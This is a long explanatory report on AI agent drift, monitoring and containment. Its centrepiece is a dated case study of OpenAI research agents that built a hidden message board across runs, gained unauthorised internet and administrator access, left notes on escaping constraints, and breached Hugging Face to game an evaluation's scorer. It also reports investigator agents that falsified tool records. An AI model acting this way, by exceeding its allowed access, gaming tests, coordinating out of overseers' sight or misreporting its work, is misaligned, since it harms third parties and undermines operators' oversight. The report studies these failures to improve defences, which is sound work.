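# AI agents that drift from their intended behaviour: containment between onset and detection

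## What drift, detection and containment mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a browser or an account. A chatbot answers and then waits, but an agent asked to speed up a slow website reads the code, edits files, runs tests, looks at the results and tries again, perhaps for hours, and usually nobody approves each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, says the important difference from earlier generative AI is that agents can act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to.

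An agent can act only where it has access, which mostly comes from credentials: passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder into a system. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent's actions can affect. A sandbox is much less effective if it has an open internet connection or a working key to an outside system in one of its files.

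The useful quantity is reach, which is everything an agent can read, change or contact with its present access, including through other systems. Reach through other systems is easy to underrate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an imaginary company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. The company checks the agent's permissions only once, on the day it goes live. Over the following months, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. Its permissions have not changed, but its reach has grown with every agent that acts on its output. This growth needs no attacker, although in the agencies' example an attacker later exploits it.

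### What counts as drift

Drift is an agent's departure from its assigned task or limits without instruction from an operator or attacker. The same guidance gives the example of an agent whose job is to maximise a system's uptime, and which disables security updates because they force reboots. This meets the literal goal, but nobody asked the agent to disable the updates. The agencies call this specification gaming and list it separately from malicious exploitation.

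In a similar real case in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions in the real world. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but the maintainer rejected it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece on the episode, warns against reading those numbers as a failure rate for commercial products, since the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. It also distinguishes permission to use a tool from authority for every use of it, and the definition of drift depends on this distinction. For example, a purchasing agent may be technically able to place an order even though its job is only to compare offers.

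In statistics and machine learning, "drift" has an older and more common meaning. A model drifts when the data it receives in use come to differ from the data it was trained on, making it less accurate. Some writers apply this sense to agents. Mirza's *Agentic drift*, a page on IBM's website, uses the term for an agent that used to perform well but gives subtly worse answers as underlying models update, training data shifts or business contexts change. This decline in quality happens over weeks or months and need not involve any single action outside the agent's limits, so there may be no moment when it begins and nothing urgent to stop. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners distinguish the two senses, advising operators to watch for "data drift" in one recommendation and "goal drift" in another.

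Drift also differs from ordinary error. An agent that puts the wrong total in a spreadsheet has done its task badly, while one that emails the spreadsheet to a stranger has done something outside its task. The distinction is less clear when instructions are vague, and many real incidents will be hard to classify. A rough test is whether the operator would complain that the agent did the work incorrectly or that it should not have done it at all.

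In hijacking, an attacker steers the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). This is not drift, because the agent is following instructions, though from the wrong person. The agencies' guidance includes a hypothetical case in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. American agencies make the same distinction. Their October 2026 definition of a "control incident", as reported in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, covers only significant "uninstructed" actions. The distinction matters for finding the cause and preventing a repeat, but much less in the first hour, when responders see an agent deleting logs and cannot yet know why.

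Drift also need not be as serious as "loss of control", the term that policy writing tends to prefer. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, use that term for situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. If an agent contacts one person it should not have and its operator stops it a minute later, the agent has drifted, but few people would say that anyone lost control of it.

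Researchers have induced one kind of drift in experiments. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal, then had them work for a while on a subgoal that only served the main one. The longer this phase lasted, the more strongly every agent in the study drifted from its original goal, though the amount varied a lot between models. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), put newer agents in charge of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. They held to their goal well under pressure, but when they were started with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. Both studies used simulations, and some of the pressure was adversarial, so their results can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents drift. But they are evidence that drift can happen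 without an attacker's instruction and that using a stronger model isn't enough to rule it out.

### The exposure window and its five delays

Onset is the first action that departs from the task or its limits. People usually date it only afterwards, by working back through logs. Containment is the state in which neither the agent nor anything it left behind can cause further effects outside its limits. The exposure window is the time between onset and containment. Dividing it into five delays is useful because each depends on different people and systems.

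In a hypothetical case, a coding agent working on an approved job starts changing customer records at 02:00 in a live database that its task does not cover.

| Delay | It ends when | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Onset to first trace | the drift leaves a record that somebody could find | 02:05, after 5 minutes |
| Trace to alert | a monitor or a person flags that record | 02:45, after 40 minutes |
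| Alert to recognition | someone able to act understands that the agent has drifted | 08:30, after 5 hours 45 minutes |
| Recognition to stop order | someone with the authority orders a stop | 09:15, after 45 minutes |
| Stop order to containment | the agent and its leftovers can do nothing more outside the limits | 11:00, after 1 hour 45 minutes |

The first three delays make up the detection gap, which lasted six and a half hours here, and the last two make up the response gap, which lasted two and a half. A faster monitor would have saved at most 40 minutes in this incident, while paying someone to read alerts at night could have saved more than five hours.

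The first delay can be close to zero where every tool keeps a log. It can also be very long, because an agent's tools may operate outside what the monitoring covers, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out. The second delay depends on the monitor, a program or model that examines an agent's actions or reasoning and raises alerts. Some monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Monitoring is difficult because agents produce enormous, repetitive logs and can work faster than people can follow.

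Drift is recognised only when someone who can act on it sees that the agent has departed from its intended behaviour, and has not just taken an odd but legitimate step. Receiving an alert is not enough, and the detection gap also stays open if a junior analyst correctly suspects drift but cannot reach anyone with authority.

Published figures are rarely labelled with the delay they measure. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security vendor, lists three intervals from 2026. A fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model had committed in May. Only the first is plainly a detection gap. The second ends when OpenAI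 told the victim, so it doesn't show how long OpenAI had already known. The third ends with confirmation, which may have come well after someone at Google recognised the problem and acted on it. The dates in the year's best-known case need similar care. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, agents at OpenAI compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a repository for AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July.

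The response gap begins with a decision about whether to stop the agent, which may also stop the business process it runs. Saul (2026), who heads a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers through security incidents, advises companies to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes organisations suspending far more than they need to because they cannot tell how far an incident has spread.

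Stopping the agent also takes time. In the invented case, suppose an engineer kills the agent's process at 09:20. The incident is not yet contained if the agent had set up a scheduled job that keeps changing records with a second key. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment, which arrests the incident, from "threat neutralization", which removes the threat before anyone relaxes the containment. He is writing about catastrophes, and his measures include shutting down power grids, but his reason for the second step applies equally to one database, because responders who lift the restrictions while the cause is still in place will face the same threat again.

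Some systems skip the human steps. The agencies' guidance recommends protocols that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and Gruetzemacher argues that certain incidents could move too fast for humans to decide what to do. An automatic cut-off can contain the agent before anyone recognises the problem, which removes the third and fourth delays.

### Why the window is a containment problem

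There is a good argument for treating the window between onset and detection as a containment problem, though people tend to describe it as a detection problem because it lasts until someone notices the drift. Detection always takes some time, and an alert alone doesn't stop the agent. Until it is contained, the agent keeps its tools and credentials, and any harm it does comes from using them. What it can reach with them therefore sets the upper limit on the harm, and that limit is in place before the first alert.

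The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners put it more strongly, writing that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" an agent can introduce. This seems right about the worst case but goes too far about expected harm, which also depends on whether the agent drifts and how quickly the drift is caught. An agent with sweeping access does no harm through drift if it never drifts, and probably does little if it is caught within a minute, so the actual harm can be far below the maximum its access allows.

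Detection and response determine how long each window lasts, while training strongly affects how often one opens. How much it helps to shorten windows or make them rarer depends on how harm builds up during them, which simple arithmetic can help illustrate.

### How harm grows with time

The numbers here are illustrative. Let r be the rate of harm at onset, say ten altered records an hour, and let W be the length of the exposure window in hours.

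If an agent does harm at a constant rate r over a window of length W, the total harm is rW, so halving the window halves the harm. At 10 records an hour, the agent affects 240 records in a 24-hour window and 120 in a 12-hour window.

But the rate may not stay constant. An agent that comes across a credential can open a system that holds further credentials, and some agents can start sub-agents to work alongside them. Suppose the rate grows exponentially at g per hour, so that t hours after onset it stands at r·e^(gt). Adding this up over the whole window gives

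harm = r(e^(gW) − 1)/g

If the rate doubles every 6 hours, g is about 0.116. In 24 hours the rate doubles four times, so e^(gW) is 16 and the bracketed term is 15. In 12 hours it doubles twice, so e^(gW) is 4 and the bracketed term is 3. Halving the window from 24 hours to 12 therefore cuts the harm by a factor of five, from about 1,300 records to about 260. More than half of the harm in the 24-hour window occurs in its last six hours. Saving an hour in any of the five delays has the same effect, because it removes an hour from the end of the window, when the rate is highest.

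This is a strong case for speed if the damage keeps growing, but it may not. Suppose the agent can reach only 200 records. At the same growth rate, it alters all of them in a little over ten hours, so the damage is the same whether the window is 12 hours or 24. Limits on access can reduce r, g and the ceiling on damage, whereas detection and response reduce only W. Which approach prevents more damage depends on whether the agent would have run out of things to damage before anyone stopped it.

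In a third kind of case, W hardly matters because the harm is complete at onset, as when the agent deletes the only copy of a file or sends a payment that nobody can recall. The tip to the Philadelphia police comes close to this, since sending it took a moment and faster detection could at best have let Anthropic withdraw it before anyone relied on it. Only safeguards that work before the act help in these cases. The agent may lack the necessary access, an approval gate (a check that must be passed before an action is carried out) may stop it, or it may not attempt the act at all. The agencies' guidance calls for a human at that gate for system resets and the deletion of critical records.

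Training can help with that last possibility. If N windows open in a year and the average harm per window is h, the year's total harm is N times h. Halving how often an agent drifts therefore halves the total in all the cases above, including the irreversible one, as long as the remaining drift is no worse than before. N also tends to rise with the length of the job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) observes that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

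Developers and operators can combine these approaches. When OpenAI explained in August 2026 why it had slowed its training, it spoke of strengthening its "monitoring, alignment, and containment safeguards". People disagree about which approach to prioritise. One view is that developers and operators should detect drift and stop the agent faster, since the last hours of the window between onset and detection may be the worst. Another is that they should limit the agent in advance to the access its task needs, so that it can do little damage even if the window is long. The third is that developers should prevent drift through how they train the model, because then there would be no drift to detect or contain.

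## How OpenAI's agents went from first signs to containment in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best documented case of agent drift so far. OpenAI, which ran the agents, has published a dated account, as have Hugging Face and a small team of outside investigators. These accounts show who noticed what and what they decided to do about it. Much of this happened well before the break-in. OpenAI's August technical report dates the first stray action to 20 April, almost twelve weeks before any agent ran a command on Hugging Face's machines.

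The agents were working on training tasks and, later, on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each ran in its own sandbox. Some sandboxes had limited web access and others should have had none. But many could fetch software from Artifactory, a package library that OpenAI hosted internally, and many used the same credential for it. The agents could reach further than their permissions showed, because one agent could leave a file in the library for any other to read, and the library had connections to the outside.

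OpenAI stresses that its customers' agents don't run under these conditions. To measure what a model can do, it runs such tests without the classifiers that screen for dangerous cyber activity, and without the system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that its products have. In tests after the incident, it found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production set-up. This is a fair reason not to use the incident to predict how commercial agents will behave, although the figure is OpenAI's own. The lack of production safeguards has less bearing on the delays. Those safeguards might have raised more alerts, but staff already had several, and the delays depended mostly on how staff interpreted them.

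The dates in the table are OpenAI's, in UTC.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known stray file to the library | No known response |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents gain unintended internet access | An internal team observes it, along with use of the message board |
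| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agent traffic causes an outage of the library | Responders take it offline, revoke credentials, block the known flaw and rebuild |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations are ready to resume | OpenAI restarts them |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | No known response |
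| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | OpenAI asks whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they hold the same stolen credentials | OpenAI blocks the evaluation, cuts network access and removes the agents' accounts |
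| 23–29 July | Versions of the main model remain to be dealt with | OpenAI shuts them down in stages |

### Signals from April to June

OpenAI says little about the file of 20 April. Its account starts on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it could not open them. It kept looking for a way to reach them, tried the package library without success, and left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, wrote a note in the library: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents were finding such notes and writing their own.

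The credential that OpenAI had given the agents already let them build this message board, so they didn't need a security flaw. They had access to the library but weren't authorized to use it for this. The board also shows how hard it is to date the onset of drift. One stray file looks like clutter, and a request for a missing file looks almost reasonable. A responder probably wouldn't stop a training run over either.

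On 26 May, agents obtained internet access through the library, relying partly on information from the message board. The same evening, other agents, whose task allowed limited web access, used tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that episode to the July break-in. At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI did not allow, both of which mattered in July. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or describe what it did next.

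OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model had access to the library and could benefit from the messages earlier models had left there.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the library and created accounts for themselves. The alert came the next day. Responders linked the scanning to ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the library as an improvised message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

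Reuters reporting suggests there were other warnings. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai cite three people who said an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. The notes resemble the message board OpenAI later described. One person also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The reporters could not establish whether the notes or the reported disconnection were related to the July break-in. OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

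### The outage, the repair and the restart

The agents kept their administrator access for another week, and on 29 June they began running their own code on the library's server. Late on 4 July their traffic made the library unavailable. The outage stopped other people's work, which made it harder to ignore than the earlier notes between agents, and responders opened a security incident on 5 July. They found an unauthorised account and altered settings, took the library offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt library was running at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the library's developer.

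As a repair of a compromised server, this was quick and competent. It also blocked the routes it targeted, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt library failed on 6 July. The next day OpenAI approved a restart. Its researchers then launched at least tens of thousands of parallel agent runs, according to the outside team's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the team work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research.

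At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public website, and by late afternoon agents had a new message board. In May they had taken two weeks to get from the first note to internet access, but after the rebuild they took less than two days. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the new board's first users ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. The rebuild did not change what that model had learned.

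### The break-in at Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the persistent research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, but without its usual safeguards in this case.

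No operator or attacker told the agents to do any of this. Their instructions limited them to one specified flaw in the program they had been given, and their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their tasks. However, agents gave each other assignments, which some may have treated as instructions, so an agent sometimes first strayed from its task because of a request from another agent that had already strayed.

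On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the agents made a Hugging Face server disclose internal configuration, including credentials. At 16:07 that day an agent ran its first command on a worker, one of the machines that process datasets for the platform. In under 13 hours the agents went from that worker to administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. By the end they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

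Sharing sped up the attack. Once one agent had found a way in and another had reproduced it, hundreds dropped other projects to join. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board beforehand took part. The speed of the attack therefore depended on how quickly a discovery spread, so the earlier calculation for harm that grows over time fits better than the one for harm at a constant rate.

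Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a system that sorts security signals with language models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Its staff then tried to analyse the attackers' log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and did in hours what they say would usually take days. The agents had spread through the company's clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

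The agents changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's summary of Hugging Face's forensic account. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

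By then much of the attack had ended for another reason. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identify as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process killed the runs. There is no sign that anyone stopped them because of the attack, so this was probably luck. Some agents kept running and copied private source code early on 13 July.

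### From disclosure to recognition

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and said that nobody yet knew which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had accessed its data. In the previous three weeks, OpenAI's own staff had found agents building a message board and taking over an internal server, but nobody is known to have connected these incidents to the intrusion. The disclosure gave them few clues, however, and OpenAI had treated the earlier problem as fixed.

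The alert of 19 July concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, where agents were still working. The activity came from accounts connected with the package library and was also unrelated to Hugging Face. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, gained full control of the machine running the library and created another administrator account. At 17:34, an agent completed one of the evaluation's assigned challenges.

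OpenAI recognised the break-in on 20 July through a routine request to Hugging Face. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the next day.

### The length of the delays

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
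| Internal team's observation (26 May) to first containment measures (20 July) | about 55 days |
| June alert (27 June) to first containment measures (20 July) | about 23 days |
| Renewed internet access (8 July) to July alert (19 July) | about 11 days |
| July alert to the first attempts to stop runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Agents' progress from one Hugging Face worker to administrator access across several clusters | under 13 hours |

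The first two figures use the date OpenAI gives for initial containment in its introduction. In its detailed chronology, responders stopped runs on the evening of 19 July, which would change the figures to 54 and 22 days. That difference is trivial compared with the agents' pace. In the 11 days before the July alert, the agents could have repeated their whole advance through Hugging Face about twenty times. Even the response on 19 July, which was fast by human standards, took more than a third as long as that advance.

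How the 23 days divide into a detection gap and a response gap depends on what the responders understood on 27 June. If they recognised that the agents had left their limits, detection was complete that day and a better monitor would have saved no time. If they took the traffic to be normal for a hacking test, the detection gap continued. The first reading seems closer, since they had identified the message board and the route into the network, though they probably lacked a reason to think that this mattered.

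These intervals cover separate runs that started and ended throughout, rather than one agent running unnoticed for 55 days. OpenAI also briefly paused some of its evaluations in July. The behaviour came back because the model, the test and the shared library were still there.

### Why the early signals did not lead to containment

Part of the explanation is organisational. OpenAI writes that in early July the existence of the message board, and the significance of agents communicating, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. This knowledge had not reached the people who could have acted on the whole pattern. OpenAI adds that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and may need several kinds of specialist to interpret.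 For example, a security responder who traces a network scan to an authorised hacking test would normally consider the scan innocent.

The amount of data probably made detection harder. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Satter and colleagues that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data these produce.

The repair of 5 and 6 July was also too narrow. Responders found and fixed the flaw that the agents had used to gain administrator access. This was necessary, but it gave little assurance about other routes, because the agents had been looking for any way around tasks they could not complete. That habit stemmed from their training and the design of the test. After the restart, the same model faced the same kind of task, could reach a rebuilt copy of the same library, and found different flaws.

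Stopping the run on 27 June would have denied the agents another week with administrator access, but it might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI did interrupt its evaluations in July, and the break-in still followed. A stop in June, followed by the same repair and restart, might only have changed when it happened. To prevent it, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the runs off until someone understood why the agents were behaving this way, or cut off their access to the library, as it did on 20 July. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes of a serious alert, and concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

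### Clean-up and leftover access

The agents' changes remained in place after their runs were stopped. An administrator account that an agent created on the afternoon of 19 July lasted until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after responders began stopping runs. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and shut down six workloads that agents had started. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and denied outbound network access to every workload in that research environment.

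On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the library, and used them to issue themselves new administrator credentials. OpenAI notes that this model came from the same family as Astra, its next release at the time, but had different post-training. Agents from earlier runs had stolen a signing key for the library on 13 July, so such material could have been there for six days. Even if a responder had stopped all of those earlier runs, later agents could still have used what they left behind to gain access.

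Finding every copy of the main model took longer. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the known workloads using that family of models and locked the model files. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It then found one more version, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. There is no evidence that this last version did anything outside its limits after 20 July, but nobody could have been sure containment was complete until OpenAI found it. Counting to 29 July would lengthen the interval since the May observation to 64 days.

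### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited the METR and Redwood team in and set the terms. It defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events in May and the response on 19 and 20 July. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they note. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

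The investigators had six days on site and around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. Nobody could read that much, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found those agents often unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents had falsified tool records. All the examples the team found were obvious small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction choices.

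The team's counts of agents and messages look solid despite all this. The team had the message board's contents as well as the transcripts, and by tracing a random sample of messages back to their senders, it estimated that its dataset covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. The delays of 55 and 23 days are less certain. They rest on OpenAI's account, because the team saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July and did not assess how staff had handled the alerts. A company has little reason to invent missed warnings, so if the account is wrong, OpenAI more likely left some out.

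Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, identifies the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents as a known omission. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions in general terms, which is enough to show that the agents broke them but not to judge whether different wording would have helped.

### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face published its own timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Fortune (2026) reports that most of these actions failed, though together they opened a path. The timeline isn't fully independent of OpenAI's account, because OpenAI contributed to it.

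Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, told Reuters that the intrusion began on 11 July. Earlier start dates include the agents' preparation for the break-in. OpenAI's date of 8 July marks their return to the internet. From 9 July they worked from a third party's computing environment that they had taken over, and Hugging Face reconstructed actions from the logs there. They were inside Hugging Face's own systems for about two and a half days, which matches a start early on 11 July.

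The accounts differ more substantially on motive. According to the summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to cheat and believed it might host the test's datasets and reference solutions. OpenAI likewise describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the purpose was cheating, but they found that the agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted information about the automated scorer, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Their version is probably more accurate, because they had access to the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face did not. If so, guarding the answer key would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

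Sources also give two dates for the companies' first contact. Wolf and three other people told Reuters that it happened on or around 20 July, while OpenAI gives 17 July. Both may be right, since the earlier contact was a customer's enquiry and only the later one concerned OpenAI's agents. The later date is the one to use for measuring the detection gap, because on 17 July OpenAI was still asking whether it was a victim.

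## The case for detecting sooner and stopping faster

The case for faster detection and response starts from the fact that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might drift. OpenAI describes an agent in its training runs that had to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, took administrator rights on its machine and used them to change the time. A rule against this might have worked, but whoever wrote the task would have had to anticipate the behaviour.

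Agents also need a good deal of access to be useful. OpenAI's sandboxes had a connection to the package library because an agent that writes software has to install software. The company says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Tighter limits can also cause problems beyond lost work. The first notes between agents in May came from agents that could not fetch a file their task required.

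If agents with wide access will sometimes drift whatever their developers do, the remaining option is to detect and stop them sooner. How soon depends on how fast the agents act. Agents as fast as the July ones could carry out most of an attack while an alert sat unread overnight. On this view, machines have to review the activity first, and sometimes stop the agents too, with people joining in afterwards.

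Monitoring also doesn't depend on knowing which safeguard failed. The July agents used software flaws that neither OpenAI nor the library's developer knew about, so nobody could have blocked those flaws specifically. But an agent that contacts outside websites from a supposedly sealed sandbox is a problem whatever route it took. All of this assumes that monitors can detect drift early without overwhelming staff with false alarms, which is a separate question.

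### Review before, during and after an action

A person or a model can review an action before it runs, while the agent is still working, or later in the logs.

| Time of review | Delay to the agent's work | How long drift can continue | What review can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Each reviewed action waits, for seconds if a model reviews it and perhaps hours if a person does | No time at all, if the reviewer recognises it | The action itself, even an irreversible one |
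| During the run | Almost none until an alert | Until someone or something responds to an alert | The rest of the run |
| Afterwards, from logs | None | The whole run, and perhaps later runs | Repeats, and use of what the agent left behind |

Reviewing actions before they run is difficult because there are so many of them. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from four and a half days of the July intrusion. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 12 days, working around the clock. In practice, a model has to do most of the reviewing, and it usually reviews only some of the actions.

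OpenAI offers customers such a reviewer, called auto-review, in its coding agent Codex. When the agent tries to use a tool in a way that needs elevated permissions, a second model examines the request and either blocks it or asks the user. This keeps the delay small, but the reviewer doesn't check anything the agent does with ordinary permissions. The agents in May built their message board with a credential that OpenAI had given them, so such a reviewer might never have seen those first notes.

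After the incident, OpenAI ran auto-review over a set of the runs involved. In what it calls preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This could help a lot, because an attack takes many steps and blocking any of them may stop or delay it. If a reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions, an attack needs five of them, and the misses are independent, all five get through only about 1% of the time. The misses probably aren't independent, though, since a reviewer that misclassifies one step is likely to misclassify similar ones.

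Another weakness is that the result comes from OpenAI itself, which reports neither the number of runs nor the number of harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged. More importantly, the reviewer was reading a finished record. In a live run, the agent would have tried something else after being blocked, as these agents did whenever Hugging Face's defenders closed a path. The test is therefore evidence that the reviewer can recognise many dangerous actions, but much weaker evidence that it would have stopped the attack.

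Review during a run can detect patterns that no single action shows, such as a stray file followed by a reply from another agent and then a scan of the network. This kind of review doesn't slow the agent down, but the agent can keep acting between the alert and the stop.

Log review comes too late for the run it examines, but OpenAI used it to date the first stray file to April. OpenAI also searched the reasoning from millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. These findings could not help Hugging Face, though they can keep the next run from starting with the same problem.

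### OpenAI's rules since the incident

Before July, OpenAI's monitoring of agents' chains of thought focused more on the coding agents its own staff used than on research runs like the ones that drifted. The company is now extending this monitoring to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It has also attached rules to the alerts.

| Rule | Delay it should shorten | Status in August 2026 |
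|---|---|---|
| Monitors notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces | Trace to alert | A goal |
| The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment | Alert to recognition | In use |
| Staff pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Recognition to stop order | An expectation of staff |
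| The system ends an evaluation by itself if nobody answers the page within a short time | Recognition and stop order together | Under development |

The third rule is the most important because it changes what happens while people are unsure. Normally a run continues until someone with authority decides to stop it, so each hour of doubt, disagreement or waiting for a manager adds an hour to the response gap. If the default is to stop, that decision has already been made, and staff who recognise drift don't need to debate it. Staff who haven't yet recognised drift must pause the run anyway, so the agent can be idle while they work out what it was doing.

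If OpenAI meets both 30-minute targets, a pause should come within about an hour of the first sign on a monitor. On 19 July the first stop came more than five and a half hours after the alert.

Whether the rule would have changed the outcome in June depends on what counts as a "false" alert. Staff who had traced the alert to an authorised hacking test could honestly have reported it cleared within half an hour. The rule helps only if clearing an alert requires showing that the agent stayed inside its limits, not just identifying the run that caused it. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between runs, and says it will settle who has the authority to order a pause. Such a list would probably have helped more in June than the 30-minute limit, because the on-call staff had already found the message board and would not have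 had to judge how much it mattered.

Stopping by default costs something each time an alert turns out to be false. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the harm per hour if it is real and the run continues, and C the cost per hour of pausing a harmless run. Pausing is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C/(C + L)

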